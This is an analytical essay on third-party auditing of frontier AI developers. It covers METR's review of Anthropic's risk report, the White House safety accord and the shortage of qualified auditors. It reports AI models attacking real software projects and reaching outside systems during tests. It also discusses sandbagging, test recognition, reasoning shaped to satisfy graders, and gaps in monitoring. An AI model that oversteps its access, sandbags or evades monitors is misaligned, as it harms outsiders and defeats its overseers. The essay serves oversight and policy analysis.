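Auditors can make a test harder to recognise by making it more realistic, but this can also lead to real damage. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model took hostile action against a real software project and its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute said no harm resulted.

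Internet access makes a test more like real use, and removing the safeguards shows what a model might do without them. Auditors at level 2 and above would remove safeguards routinely, so more thorough audits will tend to be more dangerous. The institute is among the most experienced testers in the world, so a small private firm could easily make a worse mistake.

The institute later replayed the scenario with other models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. The replay alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

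Auditors can protect outsiders by using a simulated internet that has no connection to the real one, but a simulation gives the model more clues that it is in a test. When an auditor has a good reason to use a live connection, somebody should watch the model's actions as they happen and have the power to stop the test. The contract should also state who will warn any outsider the model affects. Auditors need to protect their own files too, because the answer key to a test on biological weapons may be dangerous.

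Accidents like this also raise the question of who is liable. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who test in good faith and follow established good practice, but they warn against leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable. If neither were liable, a programmer whose project was damaged by a test would have nobody to sue.

### How far auditors share a method

By late 2026 auditors had several guides to good practice but no generally accepted standard for auditing a whole frontier developer. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time", and said its report described what its members did or were considering. The report usefully distinguishes between repeating a developer's tests, reviewing how the tests were designed, and checking whether the developer's conclusions follow from the results. It expressly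 leaves out broader auditing and regulatory compliance.

Governments have made some progress on testing. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects agreement among the institutes to make evaluation results easier to compare. Daws (2026) reported in October, in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, that AISI had also published technical guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models. Shared testing practice would help an auditor test the safeguards by attacking them, but the auditor would still need a method for judging the company's records and decisions.

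AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum operating conditions, is the closest thing to a published standard for independent frontier evaluation. It covers several matters, including who the evaluator is, what limits the developer placed on its access and what it may publish. It also bars payment that depends on the result and lets evaluators choose their own methods. Besides the loopholes on employment and donors, Bak-Coleman criticises its leniency on ties between family, friends and colleagues. Even without these weaknesses, AEF-1 would standardise evaluators' working terms more than their tests, so an evaluator could meet every condition and still use a poor test.

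In September 2026, CDT published eight factors that it considers necessary for effective outside assessment. They are meant to help people design a system of assessment, not to tell auditors how to examine a model. CDT still describes the assessment of AI systems as an open technical and policy problem, despite the guidelines from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups. One reason is that it is difficult to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system.

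A formal standard may not help much either. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has outlined a draft standard for testing and evaluating AI and intends to hand it over to the international standards process. It does not expect the draft to recommend specific methods, because these are changing too quickly. The private certificates ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 give auditors criteria to apply, but neither is a method for auditing a frontier developer as a whole.

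BABL AI, which sells AI audits, argues that accountants' standards already provide the framework and that only the content specific to AI is missing. That seems correct, but the content is the difficult part, because auditors have no existing rule for how many failed attacks are enough or how much help with a weapon is too much.

Fixing the content too early is also risky. Once a test becomes a legal requirement, developers have a reason to train for it, and a standard that takes years to revise will fall behind models that change within months. Brundage and colleagues propose setting lasting goals and letting auditors update the methods. This would leave more to the auditor's judgement, making it easier for a company to shop for a lenient auditor.

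One way to measure how far auditors share a method is to give two teams the same evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay independent watchdogs to track this kind of agreement, along with other measures of audit quality.

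## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report: an outside examination in practice

Anthropic let outsiders examine its safety claims well before any law required it to. On 20 October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In that section of its latest risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low but did not think the report had shown it.

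### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers the models the company had in mid-July. It deals with misaligned models, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR's October review covers only the misalignment section, which is mostly about Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. A misaligned model used this way could do harm that a customer's chatbot could not, such as tampering with the training of its successors.

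Anthropic rated the risk as "low", up from "very low" in February, and attributed the change to recent security incidents. On 30 July it had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

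### What METR received, and on what terms

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, which includes material that Anthropic removed before publication. They call their review "relatively lightweight".

METR had more to work with in its earlier reviews of weaker models than in the October review, which covered Anthropic's most capable models yet but was based only on a document. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which dealt with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic provided drafts and other internal materials, answered written questions and made staff available for interviews. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

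Anthropic could redact any part of the October review or veto its publication, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company, mainly to wording and clarity but also to a point of methodology, and kept all its conclusions.

A veto can matter even when the company doesn't use it, because reviewers may soften a draft to avoid one. When the company does block a review, the public may never hear of it. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and blocked the four harshest, the six published would make it look better than all ten would have. METR disclosed the veto, so readers can at least allow for this.

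### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. If that is true, a model's aims matter less, because it would struggle to carry out a harmful plan. But a model that is good at concealment might also hide that ability. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that it may have underestimated these capabilities.

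Claim 2 is that the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low. How much the incidents disclosed in July count against the company here depends on how one classifies them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this position, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The error explains how the models could reach real systems, but it does not settle whether a well-aligned model would have realised that the systems were real and stopped.

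Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour almost everywhere. Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, its examination of how it trained the current models, and its tests of those models' behaviour. It says that two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent. If Anthropic's tests cannot detect a certain kind of misalignment, they would have missed it in the earlier models too, so the first and last reasons would both fail.

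*Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, lists several training problems covered elsewhere in the same document, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. In another case, grading a model's work put pressure on its written reasoning. A model under that pressure may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which makes that reasoning worse evidence of what the model is trying to do.

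Claim 4 covers severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, such as when a model is working on safety research or believes nobody is watching. Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low here too. Tests can easily miss such behaviour, either because they never create the right situation or because the model recognises them as tests. Anthropic lists both problems as limitations.

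Claims 5 and 6 cover what would happen if a model were misaligned after all. In claim 5, Anthropic says its safeguards would be "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment was already known or appeared only in certain situations. One threat it considers here is diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks, so that no single result looks suspicious. Claim 6 covers undetected misalignment that affects nearly everything a model does, and Anthropic says its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to work against it. The distinction is sensible, because a company that uses its own models to monitor other models could not rely on the monitors in the second case.

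Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. An outsider can refute this by naming an important danger the company missed, but confirming it would be very difficult. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model, for instance by training it to serve them in secret. This risk depends less on the model than on the company's security and the honesty of its staff.

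The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may have caught errors, but it can't serve as an independent check, because the assessment is about whether Claude models can be trusted.

### How METR could agree and still reject the argument

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of limited capability. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, which much of Anthropic's case depends on. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

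The reason for a rating matters as much as the rating, as the invented figures below illustrate. They assume that a catastrophe requires the model to be misaligned, the safeguards to fail, and the model to be capable enough to cause a catastrophe once they have failed. The overall risk is the product of the three probabilities, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier conditions have been met.

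| | Analyst who trusts the training and safeguards | Analyst who trusts only the limits on capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model is misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| The safeguards fail | 40% | 80% |
| The model is capable enough | 10% | 0.5% |
| **Overall risk** | **0.08%** | **0.08%** |
| Overall risk once a new model is 50% likely to be capable enough | 0.4% | 8% |

The analysts agree about today's model and could sign the same statement about it. But when the company builds a much more capable model, the second analyst's estimate is twenty times the first's. METR's view is closer to the second analyst's, so its agreement in October gives little reassurance about later models.

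METR's reason is also weaker for Model 2. Outsiders can test a public model's capabilities themselves, but Model 2 was unreleased and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's document, so they had to rely on the company's account of what its strongest model could do.

In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) accepted a conclusion from Anthropic's February report but not the evidence for it. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, its answer options too coarse and its questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

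METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

### Whether the methods would notice a higher risk

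The October reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism even if the risk was low, because a finding of low risk is reassuring only if the methods would have detected a higher one.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the company's methods would rate the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low and 70% of the time when it is high, a "low" rating should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 16%. If the methods would instead give that rating only 10% of the time when the risk is high, the estimate should fall below 3%. (These figures are also invented.) The rating is the same in both cases, so the reader needs an assessment of the methods to know how much weight to give it, and an outside reviewer can provide one.

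Reviewers could do this part of the work by reading the document, without access to the company's systems, because an argument can fail even if every fact in it is true. To confirm that the argument succeeds, they would also have to check the facts. The review's criticisms are therefore better supported than its agreement, which Jurkovic and colleagues present only as a best guess.

### What the withheld examples changed

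METR came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because the internal version of the report gave more examples of problems than the public one. Anthropic has automated systems that review records of what its models have done inside the company, and other controls that block some actions before they happen. Anthropic admits to problems in the public report, and Mowshowitz notes an instance in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

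In this case, the redactions made the company look better than the full evidence would have. That doesn't prove bad intent, since describing what a monitoring system misses would help people evade it. But a member of the public who read all 186 pages would have been too optimistic, with no way of knowing it. METR could tell readers that the redacted version was too favorable, but not by how much.

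Preparing evidence for METR also led Anthropic to find a fourth security incident that it might otherwise have missed. Before disclosing the first three, Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no other case as serious.

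### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic's comments on the draft led only to the minor changes described above. Anthropic could have removed the criticism of its report but did not.

Anthropic responded more substantially to the May review. METR said it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the February report, and wrote a second review that took the planned changes into account. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still raised METR's main objection, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

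The company has also changed the terms for later work. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the new terms on 15 October, five days before the review appeared. Six METR staff would get almost the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. METR had agreed to the October review before this announcement, so the new terms did not apply to it.

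The first results of deeper access came in November with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another section of the August report. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic had written that AI was not yet doubling the company's pace of progress, the point at which it thought self-improving AI might become a concern, but that it was less confident of this than before. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

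The public, however, could check very little of the new evidence. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

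### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and its only authority over Anthropic is what the company chooses to give it and can take back. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks METR's staff would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if they were held to the standards that apply to accountants.

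The October review is some evidence against the fear that these ties make METR lenient. An organisation anxious to please Anthropic would probably not have called the company's report "far from adequate". But we can't tell from the review whether a reviewer without such ties would have refused to agree that the risk was low. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR cannot require Anthropic to fix its monitoring or produce a document, and the company can decline to invite it back. An auditor under the Illinois law at least has a legal right to the materials it needs.

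### An assessment of several developers

In February and March 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses how likely it was that AI agents inside these companies would start a "rogue deployment", broadly meaning one that runs without the company's authorisation or control. METR used non-public information from the companies and reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

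In the October review METR judged an argument that Anthropic had written, but in the pilot it set the question and gathered much of the evidence itself. METR (2026) lists eight open-ended challenge tasks among its sources on what the agents could do, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. To judge whether agents would attempt harmful actions, METR rated real incidents by how deceptive the agent had been and how far it had knowingly gone beyond what its user wanted. A developer has less influence over this kind of assessment because it can't steer the reviewer towards the subjects where its case is strongest. With four companies taking part, the reviewer can also compare their answers, but a month leaves little time for each company.

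An outside investigation can also reveal more than a company's own report on the same event. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own account. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered it far more revealing and alarming than OpenAI's report, which had disappointed him, particularly on how the company made decisions and on its safety culture. This is one commentator's opinion, but it supports the view that outsiders ask questions a company would rather avoid.

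### The assurance level, and what a certificate would have left out

The October review falls short of level 1 of Brundage and colleagues' four levels, at which an auditor tests the model and interviews staff. The October reviewers only read a document. METR's 2025 review is a much better example of level 1. The access announced in October 2026 comes closer to level 3 in some respects, but a few weeks of it would not provide the years of observation that level 3 requires.

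The October review was useful even though it did not provide high assurance. METR told the public that the company's evidence was weak, its monitoring was worse than it appeared and the low risk depended mainly on the limits of the current models. These findings did not require high assurance, because METR did not ask anyone to take its agreement as proof.

A yes-or-no certificate would have left out most of that, and its answer would have depended on the question. A certifier who shared METR's view could have issued a pass if asked whether the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but would have had to refuse if asked whether Anthropic's evidence was good enough to rule out misalignment. An auditor checking only whether Anthropic had followed its own policy might have passed it for publishing the risk report, without considering whether the report was convincing.

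Certificates do have advantages over reasoned reviews. An insurer, customer or government official often has to make a yes-or-no decision and may lack the time or expertise to weigh a long review. A company can also quote a review selectively. Anthropic, for example, could repeat that METR agreed the risk was low and omit the rest. And a reviewer who never has to say "fail" can describe serious faults without anything happening as a result. That is roughly what happened here, since nothing in the review obliged Anthropic to stop using Model 2 or to improve its monitoring.

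The bigger problem with a simple pass is how long it could have stayed valid. METR's review appeared more than three months after the date that Anthropic's risk report covered, and METR's main reason for agreeing with the report was the one most likely to go out of date. Many certificates last for at least a year, so a pass could have remained in force long after Anthropic had built a model to which that reason no longer applied.

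A certifier could avoid some of this by adding a few facts to the verdict. For the October review, it might say that the risk was probably low because the models' capabilities were limited, that the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, and that the finding would lapse when the company began using a substantially more capable model. An official could read that in a few seconds and know when to ask for a new examination.

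## The White House accord: six companies and the supply of auditors

METR could review Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic agreed. On 29 September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and in December they agreed to hire them by the end of the year. The promise is voluntary, but it creates demand for auditors a year before the Illinois law does.

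### What the companies signed

President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Later statements list SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Listed companies check their financial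 reporting in much the same way.

In the summer before the accord, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

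- by 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

The sequence is odd, because the auditor arrives up to a month before the standards. That could be useful if the auditor tells the company that a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor who helps write the standard should not later judge whether it was good enough.

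### What the accord leaves out

The accord has no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that misleads consumers by breaking a public promise, but Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", and the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

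There is also no date by which an auditor must finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, give the auditor very little to do for a year and still have met the deadline. Neither the accord's four layers nor the December dates require the auditor's findings to be published or sent to the government.

The auditor's task is also unclear. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the company's controls were working. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A company can choose whichever interpretation it prefers. Monitoring is continuous and could require access to every important model, while a review of controls could take a few weeks.

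Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. This is probably the accord's most serious gap, and it means two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is correct. Even the Illinois law, which lets developers choose their auditors, requires some competence and specifies what the report must contain.

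### Auditors already at work

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) mentions the accord and names as evaluators METR, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The company was also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors could serve the same purpose. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had apparently not announced an auditor by early December.

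It is unclear whether all of these groups count as auditors. The September text allows an "auditor or evaluator", which would cover a group that only tests models, but the December statement mentions only an auditor. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report would not have been enough under either version, because reading a company's description of its controls cannot establish that they work.

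Accenture's appointment involves the most money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the partnership, testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

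In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint group to sell Claude to large companies, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture's yearly revenue is around $70 billion, so it does not depend on Anthropic for its survival, but a damaging report on Claude could hurt its own sales. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks frontier companies not to do other significant business with their evaluators, and this arrangement appears to break that condition.

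### Who else could do the work

Each kind of candidate has something the others lack.

| Candidates | Size | Money | Main skills | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist research groups, such as METR and Apollo Research | Small; METR has about 35 staff | Mostly grants for METR; others also charge fees | Testing models for dangerous abilities and misalignment | Need developers' goodwill; may share donors and friends with them |
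| Security firms, such as Irregular | Small specialist teams | Fees and venture capital; Irregular announced $80 million in 2025 | Attacking models and networks | Want repeat business; investors may also own shares in developers |
| The four largest accounting firms | Around 1.5 million staff worldwide, few with frontier AI experience | Fees | Checking records and controls, signing formal opinions | Buy developers' products and help clients to adopt them |
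| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff at the UK institute in 2025 | Taxes; about £66 million a year for the UK institute | Tests that need secret information | Depend on governments that want a strong AI industry |

METR's finances show how hard it is to be completely separate from the industry. According to Gyges, it refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, which received money from Coefficient Giving, a large donor whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donor meant the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof. The free use of models seems the more practical concern, because if a developer withdrew it, METR would have to pay for that computing or run smaller tests.

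The accounting firms have decades of experience with independence rules, but some also have close ties to developers. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's products in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give Claude to its roughly 470,000 staff. A firm that earns money by helping clients adopt a model has an incentive not to report that the model is unsafe.

Even skilled auditors have accidents. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, cites a report that Irregular misconfigured a cybersecurity test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The mistake gave the model internet access, and the model broke into another company's service. The UK institute, which has far more public money, also had an accident during a test in July. So a newcomer that takes on this work to meet a December deadline should expect similar trouble.

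### Less time and more expensive tests

The existing specialists were already struggling in July. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Several groups often have to share one connection to the model, with a usage cap. If five groups split 10,000 requests a day equally and an agent needs 200 requests to complete one task, each group can run only ten tasks a day. Five days of testing would give each group 50 results, which is very few for finding rare behaviour.

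Costs are rising because models have become too good for the old tests. Harder tests use more computing power because models work on them for longer, and they can also need expensive material. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, with serious software flaws that nobody had published. Such a flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 on the market, where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, several times Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a whole level 1 audit.

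One frontier company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws. That would have been cheaper for EquiStamp, but it would have moved the risk to the owners of whatever software the model attacked. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face the week before Axios published its article.

Models also need more careful testing than they used to. In August the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. An embedded auditor who uses a staff account may therefore see the model act more cautiously than it does with other users. The auditor could repeat each test under several identities, but using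 five would take five times as much computing.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because companies take part voluntarily and testers "have to stay on their good side". The accord may help a little, because a company that has publicly promised an audit would be embarrassed if its auditor resigned over lack of access. However, the auditor gains no right to time, computing power or documents unless it negotiates one, and a small group that wants the contract has little bargaining power.

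### How many people six audits would need

The following estimate is rough, and most of its inputs are assumptions. It covers one audit a year at each of the six companies.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's article that an audit team needs someone with expertise in each job it audits at the developer. METR's team inside Anthropic has six people, so a full team might have six on alignment and AI agents, four on cybersecurity, four on biology and chemistry, three on attacking the safeguards and two on the company's own security. Another four would check records and controls, and two would lead the audit and review the work. That makes 25 people, 19 of whom would need specialist technical knowledge.

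| Kind of audit | Assumed work at each company | Full-time staff for all six | Of whom technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 8 people for six weeks | About 6 | About 5 |
| Thorough | 25 people for six months | 75 | 57 |
| Continuous | 25 people all year | 150 | 114 |

METR's entire staff of 35, which includes people who do not test models, could not fill the specialist posts on two of the 25-person teams. There is no reliable count of the people who could. If each of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations could spare ten suitable people, which is probably generous, 120 would be available. Thorough audits would need about half of them, and continuous audits nearly all. If conflicts of interest ruled out a third, the remaining 80 would be too few for continuous audits.

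The real shortage could be worse, because auditors' skills are not interchangeable. Extra alignment researchers would not help a company that needed someone to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. The people qualified to do audits also do research and test new models, and they will soon have work under the Illinois law. On the other hand, Nvidia may need a smaller team than OpenAI because it is mainly a chipmaker.

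There are plainly enough people for six limited audits, but whether there are enough auditors overall depends on the kind of audit. A company under the accord can choose the limited kind. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training as well as before release, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before its release. Such testing would shift demand towards the kind of audit in the last row of the table.

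Money seems to be less scarce than people. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded an institute called AVERI to promote outside audits and develop standards for them. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* reports that AVERI wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, 150 people would cost about $70 million a year, not counting the computing for large tests. Anthropic and Accenture alone expect to invest a combined average of at least $400 million a year.

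### Training and accrediting auditors

The obvious remedy is to train more auditors and certify the competent ones. Britain has the most detailed public plan for doing so. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, which covers AI assurance in general, from hiring software to medical tools. The department was worried about the quality of assurance, a shortage of skills and assessors' limited access to information.

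The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It preferred to start with the professionals, because the other two options depend on technical standards that are still immature. It planned to bring together professional bodies and other experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, and then a description of the skills each kind of assessor needs. These could later support a certificate or a professional register. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

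Certifying people first makes sense for frontier AI too. An examiner can test whether a candidate knows how to set up a safe test environment, spot a contaminated benchmark or explain what a failed attack proves, even though nobody agrees on how safe a model has to be. But a certificate for general AI assurance would be little evidence of these skills. British government research counted about 524 firms with more than 12,000 employees in the country's AI assurance market, but only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. Many of the employees check software for bias or help companies manage their data, and few have examined a frontier model with its safeguards removed.

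Accreditation can also reduce supply at first. *Informing Possible Futures* (2023), a background paper for a workshop on AI regulation, lists time and money as barriers that keep auditors out of a market, and says regulators have to supervise auditors' continuing competence. A strict entrance exam in January 2027 would probably exclude many capable security testers who had never needed a certificate. A provisional licence would avoid this by letting a newcomer work under an experienced auditor. An examiner could then inspect one of the newcomer's audits before granting a full licence.

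None of this could be ready by the accord's deadline. In 2024 NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, recommended federal guidance on AI audits and auditors, but the accord does not define an auditor. California's register may not open until January 2029. In the meantime, the six companies could agree on minimum qualifications themselves, since they have promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They may set a low standard for the auditors they hire, but they would have to publish it, and critics could then say what was missing.

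### Combining specialists, accountants and public bodies

A faster remedy is to combine existing skills. Desai recommends pairing technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, with assurance professionals, who know how to examine records and internal controls. In the staffing estimate above, accountants could fill most of the six non-technical posts. They could also organise the audit, check for conflicts of interest and make sure the evidence supports the conclusion.

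The danger is that neither group checks something important. Accountants might confirm that a company has a signed record of every safeguard test, while the specialists confirm that the safeguards work on the model they received. If nobody checks that customers use that same model, the joint conclusion could be wrong even if both groups did their own work correctly. One person therefore has to be responsible for the whole audit and know enough about both kinds of work to notice the gap. Probably very few people have that knowledge.

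Government institutes are the best choice for the most sensitive tests, because judging whether a model gives real help with a nuclear or biological weapon may require secret information that a private auditor should not have. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that CAISI, the federal testing centre, agreed in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. It already had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. If CAISI took over the biology and chemistry tests for the accord, private auditors would need 24 fewer specialists for six continuous audits.

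The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further. Commenting on a plan that assumes a new private industry of assessors, it argues that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. That is a good argument while there are so few companies, because a government could hire one team for all of them, avoid rewarding lenient auditors with more work and compare the companies' methods directly.

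But CAISI's role depends on politics. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that CAISI had no role in the White House's June order on AI, and that the Commerce Department declined to answer questions about this. Trump has also resisted new safety rules, and AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. None of this proves that officials would soften a test result, but CAISI is not dependable enough to be the only safeguard, because the government can ignore it or cut its funding.

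Government testers need enough staff too. Under the plan that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but a developer could release its model anyway if the agency missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little effect. Europe's code of practice for large models can excuse a developer from outside evaluation if it fails to find a qualified evaluator.

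For now, it would be most sensible for public institutes to run the tests that need secret information and for private teams to do the rest, including the long work of checking records and internal controls. The private auditor would still need to know what the institute tested and on which version of the model. If the result had to remain secret, the institute could give the auditor a short statement of its conclusion, and the auditor could say in its report that it had taken this conclusion on trust.

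### Using AI to audit AI

AI could do some of the auditors' reading. After Anthropic discovered its fourth security incident, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts of work by Anthropic's models. One person spending two minutes on each would have needed about 160 working years. An auditor with similar tools could examine far more transcripts than the small samples people have time to read, and specialists could then investigate the suspicious ones.

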